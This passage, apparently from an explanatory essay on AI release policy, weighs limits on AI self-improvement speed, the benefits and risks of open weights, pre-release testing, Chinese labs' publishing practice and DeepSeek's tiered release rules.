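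Liu reports that on 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested considering a limit on how quickly AI systems can improve their own successors. In the basic sum, this would lower the rate of change instead of widening the margin. In the security example, halving the speed would move the next threshold from 6 months away to 12, just enough time to finish the work. But a limit that applied to only one company would meet the same objection as a pause.

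Wide margins also keep useful models from people who need them. Tse and colleagues point out that open weights, besides helping defenders and researchers, spread power beyond a few firms and make it easier to adapt models to languages that large companies neglect. They cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s view that such benefits may outweigh the added risk. A developer that withholds weights because of a false alarm can publish them later, but a clinic without a reliable internet connection may have no model to use until then.

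Critics reply that this is no excuse for skipping the tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* considers it unlikely that DeepSeek's V3.2 was dangerous, but argues that developers have to find out whether a model crosses the threshold before they publish it. It cites Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that could produce child sexual abuse material. People discovered this only after its release, and copies kept circulating after the original was taken down. Testing burdens a developer far less than withholding a model does, so a developer that objects to a wide margin can still accept a strict test.

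It is harder to predict whether competitors will follow. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that since January 2025 observers have expected the Chinese government to force a more closed approach, yet Chinese companies have kept publishing weights. However, Actualno reports that Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced hacking abilities. This keeps most of a model's usefulness, but the protection lasts only if further training can't easily restore the missing abilities.

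Under DeepSeek's policy, its next model is more likely to count as L2 or L3 and face stricter conditions if its rivals Alibaba and Moonshot hold back their most dangerous models. If either of them publishes a stronger model first, DeepSeek may release an equally dangerous one under L1, without the committee's approval.
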